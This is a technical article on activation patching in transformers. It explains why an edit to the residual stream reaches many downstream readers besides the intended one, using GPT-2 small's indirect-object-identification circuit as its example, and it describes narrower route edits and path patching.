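# Scope limits in circuit patching: how an edit to one route affects other readers of a shared subspace

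## The residual stream, attention heads and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Language models are almost always transformers, and researchers often explain a model's behaviour by proposing a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim is responsible for it. To test the claim, they replace an internal state partway through the model's computation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and observe the effect on the output.

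Such an edit can spread further than the researcher intended, because the parts of a transformer exchange information through a single vector for each piece of text. A change to that vector reaches everything later in the model, whichever connection the researcher had in mind. This matters for the scope of a circuit claim, which is the components, connections, text positions, inputs and outcome it covers. If the edit also reached other parts of the model, the experiment may support a claim about the whole edited state but still be weak evidence about the one connection under study.

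### The residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every token position it computes a score for each token that might come next. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The computation starts from an embedding, a vector that encodes which token stands at the position and where in the text it stands. A stack of layers follows, and each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector at a position; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At position $i$, the state that enters layer $\ell$ is

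$$h_i^{(\ell)} = e_i + \sum_{k<\ell}\Big(\sum_{n} a_i^{(k,n)} + m_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding, $a_i^{(k,n)}$ the output of head $n$ in layer $k$, and $m_i^{(k)}$ the output of that layer's MLP. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which researchers have run many of these experiments, the vector has 768 entries, and there are 12 layers with 12 heads each.

The stream does no processing of its own. If a head in layer 9 depends on a head in layer 3, the earlier head's output reaches the later head only as one term in a sum, and it stays in the sum unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix multiplies the sum to produce the logits. Because that step is linear, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum with one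 term for each head, each MLP and the embedding.

Here, a reader is any component that takes the residual stream as input: a head's query, key or value map, an MLP, or the unembedding. Reading means multiplying the residual stream vector by a weight matrix. Before each of these steps, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which centres and rescales the vector. Elhage and colleagues omit layer normalisation from their equations because, up to a variable scale, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, and the equations below omit it too.

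### What one attention head computes

Take a head at position $i$, which can draw on position $i$ itself and on every earlier position $j$. It multiplies the residual stream by three matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value. In GPT-2 small each has 64 entries. The score for position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, and a softmax over all available positions turns the scores into attention weights:

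$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The division (by 8, in GPT-2 small) goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Its authors suspected that long vectors give large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where gradients are too small for training. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix maps the result back to the full width of the stream:

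$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so lowering the weight on one position raises the weight on others. Suppose a head attends over two positions with scores 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an edit lowers the first score to 0, both weights become 0.5, and the second position gains influence even though its score hasn't changed.

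Substituting the first set of equations into the others shows how the work divides:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, h_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

Only two of the head's four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, enter the score. They form the QK route, which determines how much the head attends to each position. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV route, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two routes separately with a thought experiment in which they run a model once to record its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In a transformer without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

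The two routes have separate weights but a common input. The vector $h_j$ supplies both the key and the value for position $j$. The vector $h_i$ supplies the query and also, because a head can attend to its own position, a key and a value. An earlier head's output can therefore change where a later head attends by altering its queries or keys, which is a QK connection. It can also change what the later head copies by altering its values, which is an OV connection.

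### Subspaces

If a residual stream had only two entries, every state would be a point on a plane. A tilted straight line through the origin of that plane is a one-dimensional subspace, because adding two vectors that lie along it, or scaling one of them, gives another vector along it. During training, a model might learn to use this line to encode whether the repeated name in a sentence came first or second, with points far up the line meaning "first" and points far down meaning "second". To read this information from a state, one drops a perpendicular from its point to the line and notes where it lands. Moving the point parallel to the line changes this information, while moving it at right angles to the line changes only whatever else the state holds.

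Because the line is tilted, both entries change when the information changes, and neither entry holds it alone. This is usually true in real models, because nothing in the architecture favours individual entries of the stream as units of meaning. A subspace may take up one, ten or fifty of the stream's 768 dimensions.

Each reader also has directions that it responds to. A query map with 64 outputs responds to at most 64 independent directions of the stream, and changes along the rest don't affect its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads this small can easily use disjoint subspaces and never interact. They also expect the stream's dimensions to be in high demand, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A researcher has to measure whether two particular readers share a direction.

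### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an internal state of one run with the corresponding state from a run on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the donor run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its internal states. In the base run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", unedited, for comparison. In the patched run, the model processes the base prompt again, but the researcher replaces one chosen component's state with the stored donor state. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. Many papers refer to clean and corrupted runs, and either can be the donor.

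The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the donor's. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this logit-difference measure to the alternatives because it cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally, and because it suits a model whose components add their contributions together. Probability is less consistent, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. The base run puts a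 high logit on the base answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its output will lower that logit and look like a partial success. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Ablation removes a state, whereas patching swaps it for the state from another prompt. To ablate a state, the researcher overwrites it with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value from a random other input. The two techniques answer different questions because one state holds many things at once. At "The Colosseum is in", the state may encode the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence states a location. Ablating it disturbs the output if any of these matters. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and a patch from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language. Researchers often combine the methods.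 In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, for example, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ablate subspaces of the residual stream, block single attention connections and patch whole states, all in the same small models.

The direction of patching also affects the result. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply the right input. Patching A's state from a successful run into a failing one doesn't improve the answer, because B's input is still wrong. But patching A's state from the failing run into the successful one breaks the answer. The first experiment tests whether A's state is enough to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary. A researcher who ran only the first would wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

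### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in this literature, and the recurring example here, performs indirect object identification (IOI). After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) labels the positions that matter: IO is the indirect object, Mary; S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject, John; and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Across 100,000 such prompts, the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's in 99.3% of cases and by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject. For patching, Zhang and Nanda create the second prompt by changing S2 to "Mary", which keeps the sentence natural and makes "John" the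 correct answer.

Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes correspond to the main steps of the task: detecting the repeated name, ruling it out, and outputting the remaining name. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | A signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
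| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | A signal that lowers later heads' attention to the subject |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | A copy of the name they attend to |

The S-inhibition heads receive the duplicate-token heads' signal through their values and carry it from S2 to END, which is an OV connection. At END they add their output to the residual stream, from which the name movers compute their queries. With the signal present, the scores for John's positions fall, the softmax shifts weight to Mary, and the name movers copy her name. The S-inhibition heads thus act on the name movers through a QK connection. Wang and colleagues showed this with path patching, which confines the change to chosen connections. When they altered only the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries, attention to S1 rose at the expense of IO. The circuit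 also contains backup heads, which take over some of the copying after a researcher ablates the name movers.

Wang and colleagues separated two parts of the signal by ordinary activation patching. They took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from donor prompts in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both were reversed. The unedited logit difference on these prompts was 3.55. Reversing the identity alone reduced it to 1.77, reversing the position alone reduced it to −0.99, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. The negative values mean that the model favoured the wrong name. Position therefore had a larger effect than identity. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) later found that the signal each S-inhibition head passes to name mover 9.9 is generally concentrated in one or two directions of the residual stream. Moving the output of head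 8.10 along one such direction was enough to switch whether 9.9 avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, much as in the two-dimensional picture.

In the position-and-identity experiment, the model recomputed everything after the patched heads, so the figures measure the signal's total effect on the answer, through whichever later components received it. Layer order limits which components an edit can affect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the IOI circuit as a test bed partly because an edit to the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 can affect ten of the heads under study, in layers 10 and 11, but not ten others in layer 8 and earlier, or the remaining heads of layer 9, which run in parallel with the edited pair.

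Suppose a researcher wants to change where name mover 9.9 attends from END, to find out how much the answer depends on it. The signal that steers its attention is in $h$ at END, so the researcher edits $h$ there, just before layer 9. This changes the query of 9.9 as planned, but the edited $h$ also reaches the other eleven heads of layer 9, the layer's MLP, every component of layers 10 and 11, and the unembedding. Head 9.9 also computes a key and a value from it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images along with text, calls the broad edit a residual patch and the narrow one a key patch. A residual patch replaces the whole vector, and all later computation runs on the result, while a key patch recomputes one head's attention scores and leaves its values and all other heads unchanged. After a residual patch, a switch from "Mary" to "John" could come from the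 attention of 9.9, from any of the other readers, or from several of them together.

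## Why one edit reaches several readers

Every edit to the residual stream adds some vector $\delta$ to $h$. In activation patching, $\delta$ is the donor state minus the base state, and in an ablation it is the replacement minus the original. If reader $j$ has the weight matrix $W_j$, the edit changes what it reads from $W_j h$ to

$$W_j(h+\delta) = W_j h + W_j\delta$$

An edit $\delta$ leaves reader $j$'s input unchanged exactly when $W_j\delta = 0$. This means that $\delta$ lies in the kernel of $W_j$, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero.

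It is easy to choose an edit $\delta$ that lies in the kernel of a single reader. A query map in GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 64, so its kernel has at least 704 dimensions. But the edit at END just before layer 9, meant only for the query of name mover 9.9, reaches 112 readers: three input maps in each of 36 heads, three MLPs and the unembedding. To avoid affecting the other 111, $\delta$ would have to lie in all of their kernels at once.

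### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has only two entries and the current state is $h = (2, 1)$. The target query reads the direction $(1, 0)$, so it equals the first entry, 2. A neuron in a later MLP adds the two entries, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is $\text{ReLU}(2 + 1 - 2) = 1$. The researcher wants to change the query from 2 to −2.

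Setting the first entry to −2 changes the query as intended, but it also switches the neuron off, because the neuron now computes $\text{ReLU}(-2 + 1 - 2) = 0$.

The neuron depends only on the sum of the two entries, so an edit that preserves the sum preserves the neuron's output. Adding $(-4, +4)$ still changes the query to −2, and because the sum is unchanged, the neuron still outputs 1. But a third reader, which uses only the second entry, now receives 5 instead of 1, and the vector has more than doubled in length.

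| Edit | State | Target query | Neuron | Third reader | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| (−4, 0) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 |
| (−4, +4) | (−2, 5) | −2 | 1 | 5 | 5.39 |

No other edit does better, because protecting the neuron requires the second entry to rise by as much as the first falls, while protecting the third reader requires the second entry to stay the same. Only an edit of zero meets both conditions. If the stream had a third entry that the neuron included in its sum and the other two readers ignored, the edit $(-4, 0, +4)$ would work, unless a fourth reader used the third entry.

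### The effect as a sum over readers

Imagine that each reader received its own copy of $h$, so that a researcher could edit one copy at a time. The output $z$, for example the logit difference, would then depend on all the copies, and for a small edit to every copy the chain rule gives

$$z(h+\delta) - z(h) \approx \sum_j g_j^{\top} W_j\,\delta$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to reader $j$'s input, with everything after the reader recomputed. The term for $j$ therefore includes any effect of the edit that passes through reader $j$ to later components. The intended route contributes one term, and the off-target effect is the sum of the others.

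Measuring $z$ gives only the total effect of an edit. Suppose the output in the two-dimensional example is the query minus the neuron's output, so that $z = 2 - 1 = 1$. The first edit changes it to $-2 - 0 = -2$. The total effect is −3, with −4 from the query and +1 from the neuron. A researcher who attributed all of it to the query would underestimate the query's effect by a quarter. If the neuron's output counted four times as much, the two contributions would cancel and the query would seem to have no effect.

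The IOI circuit contains contributions that oppose each other in this way. Besides the name movers, Wang and colleagues identified two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which push the output towards the wrong name. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the harm these heads do depends on the S-inhibition signal. Ablating 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 was missing. For 11.10, the figures were 0.83 and 0.41. An edit that removes the signal at END therefore lowers the logit difference by misdirecting the name movers and raises it by weakening the negative ones. Some of that increase may pass through the name movers, because the harm from 10.7 also depends on them.

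A researcher can also divide the edit into perpendicular parts instead of dividing the effect among readers. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole edit. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts move the output back. In the example, the edit $(-4, +4)$ consists of $(-4, 0)$ and $(0, +4)$, and the second part restores the sum that the first part lowered.

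*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) examines the error caused by leaving one reader out of an analysis. The MLP in a layer reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's output. A simple additive model ignores this interaction and removes only the head's own output. Khemais derives an approximation of the change in the MLP's output as a gradient times the removed vector, as in the sum above, with an error that grows at most with the square of that vector's size. In 39 ablation setups on small transformers trained for a synthetic task, the additive model predicted the edited network less well where the neglected interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

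The formula assumes that each reader responds in proportion to the edit, but this is often false for large edits. At $h = (2, 1)$, the neuron's output falls by 1 for each unit decrease in the first entry, so the formula predicts that the first edit will change the output by −4. The actual change is −1, because the output stops at zero. If $z$ is the query minus the neuron's output, the formula predicts a total effect of 0, but the true effect is −3.

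For a component and everything that bypasses it, Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the part of the effect that this kind of sum misses. If switching the prompt changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypassing state by $\delta_B$, the missing part is

$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the output as a function of the stream (its matrix of second derivatives). It vanishes if the remaining layers act as a linear map plus a constant. In GPT-2 small it can be large. On 1,000 IOI prompts, they replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with outputs from prompts in which no name repeats, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 heads instead lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects added, replacing all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but the measured fall was 3.68.

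### Why safe directions run out in GPT-2 small

Leaving one head's query unchanged places 64 linear conditions on the 768 entries of $\delta$. The eleven other heads in layer 9 impose 704 conditions, and if these are all independent, 64 free dimensions remain, which one more head would use up. The 36 heads of layers 9 to 11 have 2,304 query dimensions, three times the width of the stream, not counting their keys and values or the 3,072 neurons in each MLP.

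Much of the stream might still be free despite the 2,304 conditions, since most of them would be repeats if many heads read the same few directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked this in the trained weights in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They found that after layer 8 no subspace lies in the kernel of every later query matrix, so at least one later query reads some of any edit. Including the key maps, value maps and MLPs can't bring back a safe direction, because each further reader only adds conditions.

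They wanted to separate the directions that affect the IOI task from those that don't, but if they had counted every direction that any later query reads, the relevant subspace would have been the entire stream. As a proxy, they stacked the query matrices of the three name movers and counted only the 192 dimensions that these matrices read. This subspace has a quarter of the stream's dimensions, so a random vector of length 1 would on average have a component of length about one half in it.

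With this proxy they examined two directions in the stream at END, after layer 8, that encode which name came first. They had trained one by distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it produces a chosen change in the output. The other was the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, the direction to which their attention is most sensitive. They patched each direction whole, then only the part inside the 192 dimensions, then only the part in the name movers' kernel. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

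| Direction | Whole | Part the name movers' queries read | Part in their kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with DAS | 140.7% | 127.5% | 13.9% |
| Gradient of attention scores | 111.5% | 106.5% | 2.2% |

Most of the effect came from the part of the trained direction that the name movers' queries can read. The kernel part, which those query matrices map to zero, still lowered the logit difference by 13.9%, so it must have acted through other readers or normalisation. Makelov and colleagues conjecture that the trained direction has the larger effect because it contributes to all the later heads, including the backup name movers.

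The figures for the readable part also don't show how much of the effect the name movers carried. The name movers can read any direction inside their 192 dimensions, but other heads may read it too, so the 127.5% includes whatever those heads contributed. The proxy indicates that the name movers had access to the edit, but measuring their share of the effect requires further experiments.

### Normalisation, softmax and persistence

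So far, each reader has received $W_j h$ directly. In GPT-2, layer normalisation comes first:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - m(h)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(h) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(h)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\text{Var}(h)$ their variance, $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned vectors, and $\odot$ entrywise multiplication. Because the denominator depends on the whole vector, an edit that lengthens $h$ shrinks what every reader receives, even a reader whose kernel contains $\delta$.

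In the two-dimensional example, normalisation is enough to undo the careful edit. A simplified normalisation rescales every state to the original length of 2.24. After the edit $(-4, +4)$ the length is 5.39, so the normalisation multiplies both coordinates by 0.42. The target query becomes −0.83 instead of −2. The sum that feeds the neuron falls from 3 to 1.25, which is below the threshold of 2, so the neuron switches off after all. A perturbation that leaves one matrix's output unchanged can still change the final result. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that edits chosen to satisfy $A\delta = 0$ for one linear readout $A$ preserve that readout but do not guarantee that later decisions stay the same.

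Trained models use this coupling. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron whose activation sharply increases the normalisation scale while leaving the order of the predicted tokens largely intact. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such neurons act in the last layer of GPT-2 small. The unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but its response drops almost to zero for roughly the dozen weakest of its 768 independent input directions. These neurons write almost exclusively into that near-kernel.

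To find out how the neurons still affect the output, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of text. They then repeated the ablation with the denominator of the final normalisation fixed at its original value. The two results didn't differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the six neurons under study, and in some cases fixing the denominator left only a small fraction of the effect. These neurons change the model's confidence in its prediction but rarely change the top token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar effect for some directions in the near-kernel, though ablating others there made little difference.

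This coupling also affects the logit difference. Apart from constants, the final scale divides both answers' logits, so a larger scale shrinks the difference between them. An edit that raised the scale by 10% would lower a logit difference of 3.5 to about 3.2 without altering any information about the names. Ablation tends to have the opposite effect, because removing a component's output usually shortens the vector, which lowers the scale and amplifies everything that remains in the stream. On the tokens where the ablated heads had mattered most, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the scale fell in 90.66% of cases when the heads' outputs were replaced with those from another input, and in all cases when they were replaced with zero.

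Softmax couples positions in a similar way. Suppose an edit at position $p$ changes a later head's score for that position and no other. For a small change, the attention weights respond as

$$\frac{\partial A_{ip}}{\partial s_{ip}} = A_{ip}(1 - A_{ip}), \qquad \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ip}} = -A_{ij}A_{ip} \quad (j \neq p)$$

The other positions lose weight in proportion to the weight they had. For larger score changes, the weight responds far from linearly. If a head gives position $p$ a weight of 0.02 and the edit raises the score by 4, the first equation gives a new weight of about 0.10, but the true weight is 0.53.

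How much of an edit's effect passes through the attention weights depends on the edit's direction. In six models with up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched states at thousands of sites, then repeated the patches with all later attention weights held at their base-run values. Patches of the whole state kept 90% of their summed effect, while patches along single directions trained with DAS kept 61%. DAS training favors directions that change the output by any available means. One of these is raising a later head's attention to the edited site, even where the whole-state patch leaves that attention low. Such a direction can act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which is how the subspace patching illusion arises.

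The edit also outlasts the computation it was meant for. The researcher who redirects 9.9 needs the changed state only while layer 9 computes its queries, but $\delta$ stays in the sum until a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete information this way. Some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of the direction they read, and some heads attend mainly to their own position and write a negative copy of what is there. Every remaining layer reads the edit unless such a component reads the edited direction and removes the edit partway through the model.

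A persistent edit reaches more readers at some positions than at others. END is the last token of the IOI prompt, so only computations at END can use a state edited there. S2 has four tokens after it, so an edit at S2 supplies changed keys and values to heads at S2 and at those four positions in every later layer.

### When the problem is mild

An unwanted reader's term $g_j^{\top}W_j\delta$ is small if its matrix barely responds to $\delta$ or if the output barely depends on that reader, even if $\delta$ is not exactly in the kernel. The number of dimensions an edit covers is a poor guide to the size of its effect. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured, in nats, how far edits at one early layer shifted the next-token distribution. Randomising a subspace of about four dimensions shifted it by 0.052, and halving the state along thousands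 of other dimensions shifted it by 0.047. The same work found that later layers could partly repair damage to narrow subspaces close to the prediction, so a small final effect may also mean that several readers changed and others compensated.

Later edits have fewer readers. Just before layer 11, an edit at END can reach 38 of the 112 readers that it could reach before layer 9, and after layer 11 only the unembedding is left. Gradient estimates of an edit's effect are also accurate at that last point. Tanyel and Ayvaz estimated the effect of replacing the whole final state from gradients taken midway between the base and donor states, and their typical error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the true effect across thirteen models. But a researcher can't always move an edit later. For example, an edit after layer 9 can't be used to test the query of 9.9, which depends on the stream before that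 layer. Even after the last layer, an edit can still act through the final normalisation.

The sum over readers is also more accurate when the base and donor prompts are similar, because this keeps $\delta$ small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by patching them in each direction, from the successful run into the failing one and the reverse. If the effects of components added, the two rankings would agree. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, 0.919 for IOI prompts with the names swapped, and 0.509 for IOI prompts paired with ones in which no name repeats. Even with similar prompts, the sum still includes the unwanted terms.

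The problem nearly disappears in models that keep each piece of information in its own perpendicular subspace, read only by the components that need it. Tracr, a program that compiles human-written code into transformer weights, builds models like this. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction between any component and the rest of the network. Trained language models don't separate information as cleanly. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) studied behaviours such as refusing a request or flattering the user in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing the subspace associated with one behaviour also changed others, often about as strongly as the intended one.

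## Confining an edit to one route

The sum over readers treats each reader as if it had its own copy of the residual stream, and a researcher can create such a copy in software. The software can intercept the multiplication that produces a head's query, key or value and give it a different input, leaving the stream unchanged. This route edit changes what one chosen reader receives, whereas a residual edit changes the stream itself.

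### Where to edit

The example is again how much the answer depends on where name mover 9.9 attends from END. The base prompt repeats "John". The donor prompt has "Mary" at S2 instead, so its state at END contains a signal against Mary. The table lists possible edits from widest to narrowest, and its fourth column counts the readers that take the edited vector as direct input.

| Edit | What changes | What stays fixed | Direct readers | Question |
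|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual vector at END, before layer 9 | All 768 entries | Keys and values at earlier positions | 112 | Does the state at END determine the answer? |
| Subspace of that vector | The part inside the subspace | The perpendicular part | Up to 112 | Do these directions affect the answer? |
| Output of 9.9 at END | The vector that 9.9 adds to the stream | The other heads of layer 9 | 76 | Does what 9.9 writes affect the answer? |
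| Input to the query map of 9.9 | What $W_Q$ receives | The stream; the keys and values of 9.9 | 1 | Does this information steer where 9.9 attends? |
| Query of 9.9 | 64 entries | The stream; the keys and values of 9.9 | None | Does the answer depend on where 9.9 attends? |
| Score of 9.9 from END to S1 | One number before the softmax | The query, keys, values and other scores | None | Would more attention to S1 change the answer? |
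| Masked connection from END to S1 | The weight on S1 becomes 0 | The scores of all other positions | None | Does 9.9 need to read S1? |

Replacing the whole vector can't miss information that the state at END contains, in whatever form the model encodes it. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with wide edits such as this one, moving to smaller components, and testing individual connections last. A subspace patch adds only part of the difference between the two runs:

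$$h' = h + P\,(h^{\text{donor}} - h)$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. This narrows the information the edit contains, but the edit still affects every reader whose kernel doesn't contain the change.

Editing the output of head 9.9 doesn't affect the other heads in layer 9, because they run in parallel with it. But the edit can't separate the head's two routes. A head's output may differ between runs because it attended to a different position or because it copied different content from the same position.

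Replacing the entire input to the query map with the donor state gives the donor's query, so it has the same effect as replacing the query itself. Editing the input is better when the researcher wants to change only part of it, such as one direction or one earlier head's contribution.

Queries and keys also differ in how many positions an edit affects. The query of 9.9 at END enters only the scores from END. Its key at S1 enters the scores for S1 from S1 itself and every later position, so editing that key can change the head's output at all of these positions. A researcher interested only in the prediction at END can recompute just the score from END. With the donor prompt used here, a key patch at S1 would have no effect. The two prompts are identical up to S2, and a token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so both runs have the same key at S1. The null result would come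 from the choice of prompts and would not be evidence about how 9.9 uses its keys.

A value edit changes what the head copies while its attention weights stay fixed. If the value at position $j$ changes from $v_j$ to $v_j^{\text{new}}$, the head's output at position $i$ changes by

$$A_{ij}\,W_O\,(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j)$$

so the edit has little effect at positions that the head barely attends to. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* applies query, key and value patches separately to the same heads. A query patch changes what a head looks for, a key patch changes what its query matches against, and a value patch changes what it brings back.

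The narrowest edits act on the attention pattern directly. In the example below, 9.9 attends from END over only three positions, with made-up scores.

| Edit | Scores (IO, S1, S2) | Weight on IO | Weight on S1 | Weight on S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Donor query | 1, 3, 0 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Score for S1 raised to 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| S1 masked | 3, blocked, 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

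To mask a connection, the researcher sets its score, before the softmax, to the most negative number available. The lost weight goes to the other positions, so masking S1 here makes the head copy Mary slightly more strongly. This shows only that 9.9 can copy Mary without reading S1 on this prompt. Raising the score shows that the head would also copy John if it attended to S1.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines three such edits for every pair of positions within a head. One replaces the value at position $j$ and keeps the attention weights. The other two each change a single attention score, one by using the donor's query with the base run's key and the other by using the base run's query with the donor's key. A positive result with the donor's query means that the relevant difference between the prompts is at the attending position,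 and a positive result with the donor's key means that it is at the position being attended to.

### Path patching

Many questions about a circuit concern the link between two components. If S-inhibition head 8.10 steers name mover 9.9, the researcher wants to change what 8.10 contributes to the query of 9.9 and nothing else. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. The sender is one head. The receiver is the query, key or value of one or more later heads, or the final state of the stream. Freezing a component means overwriting its output with its base-run value, so that it can't respond to the edit. With 8.10 as the sender and the query of 9.9 as the receiver, the procedure is:

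1. Run the model on the base prompt and on the donor prompt, and store the internal states of both runs.
2. Begin a third run, on the base prompt. Replace the output of 8.10 with its donor value and freeze all the other heads.
3. Let this run continue, recomputing the MLPs and layer normalisation.
4. At layer 9, compute the query that 9.9 would form from the altered stream, and save it. The query has no effect on this run, because the output of 9.9 is frozen too.
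5. Run the model on the base prompt a fourth time, with 8.10 unedited. Replace only the query of 9.9 with the saved one, and let everything after it respond normally.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect as the difference in output between the fourth run and the unedited base run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Their donor prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeated. The altered stream exists only in the third run, and only the saved query carries over to the fourth, so the other eleven heads of layer 9 receive the original output of 8.10 in the fourth run.

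Leaving out normalisation, the saved query is

$$q = W_Q\Big(h + (a^{\text{donor}} - a^{\text{base}}) + \sum_k (m_k^{\text{new}} - m_k^{\text{base}})\Big)$$

where $a$ is the output of the sender and the sum runs over the MLPs between sender and receiver. Freezing the MLPs as well would remove the sum. The result would then show whether 9.9 reads the vector that 8.10 wrote. With the MLPs recomputed, it shows whether information from 8.10 reaches 9.9 without another head carrying it, although an MLP may have transformed it on the way. If the donor output of 8.10 lowered the stream along some direction by 2, and an intervening MLP restored half of the drop, the query map would receive a drop of 1 with that MLP recomputed and 2 with it frozen.

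The choice matters more when the sender is far from the receiver. Only one MLP comes between 8.10 and 9.9. Eight come between duplicate-token head 0.1 and the value of 8.6, so a strong effect on that path doesn't establish that 8.6 reads the output of 0.1 in its original form. The MLPs also contribute to this task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still perform it when they knocked out any one MLP other than the first, but not when they knocked out all of those together. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also recomputed the MLPs when they traced circuits in the larger GPT-2 medium. Running path patching both ways would show how much of a connection depends on the MLPs.

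Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish two arrangements that patching whole components cannot. In the first, a component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or cancels its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

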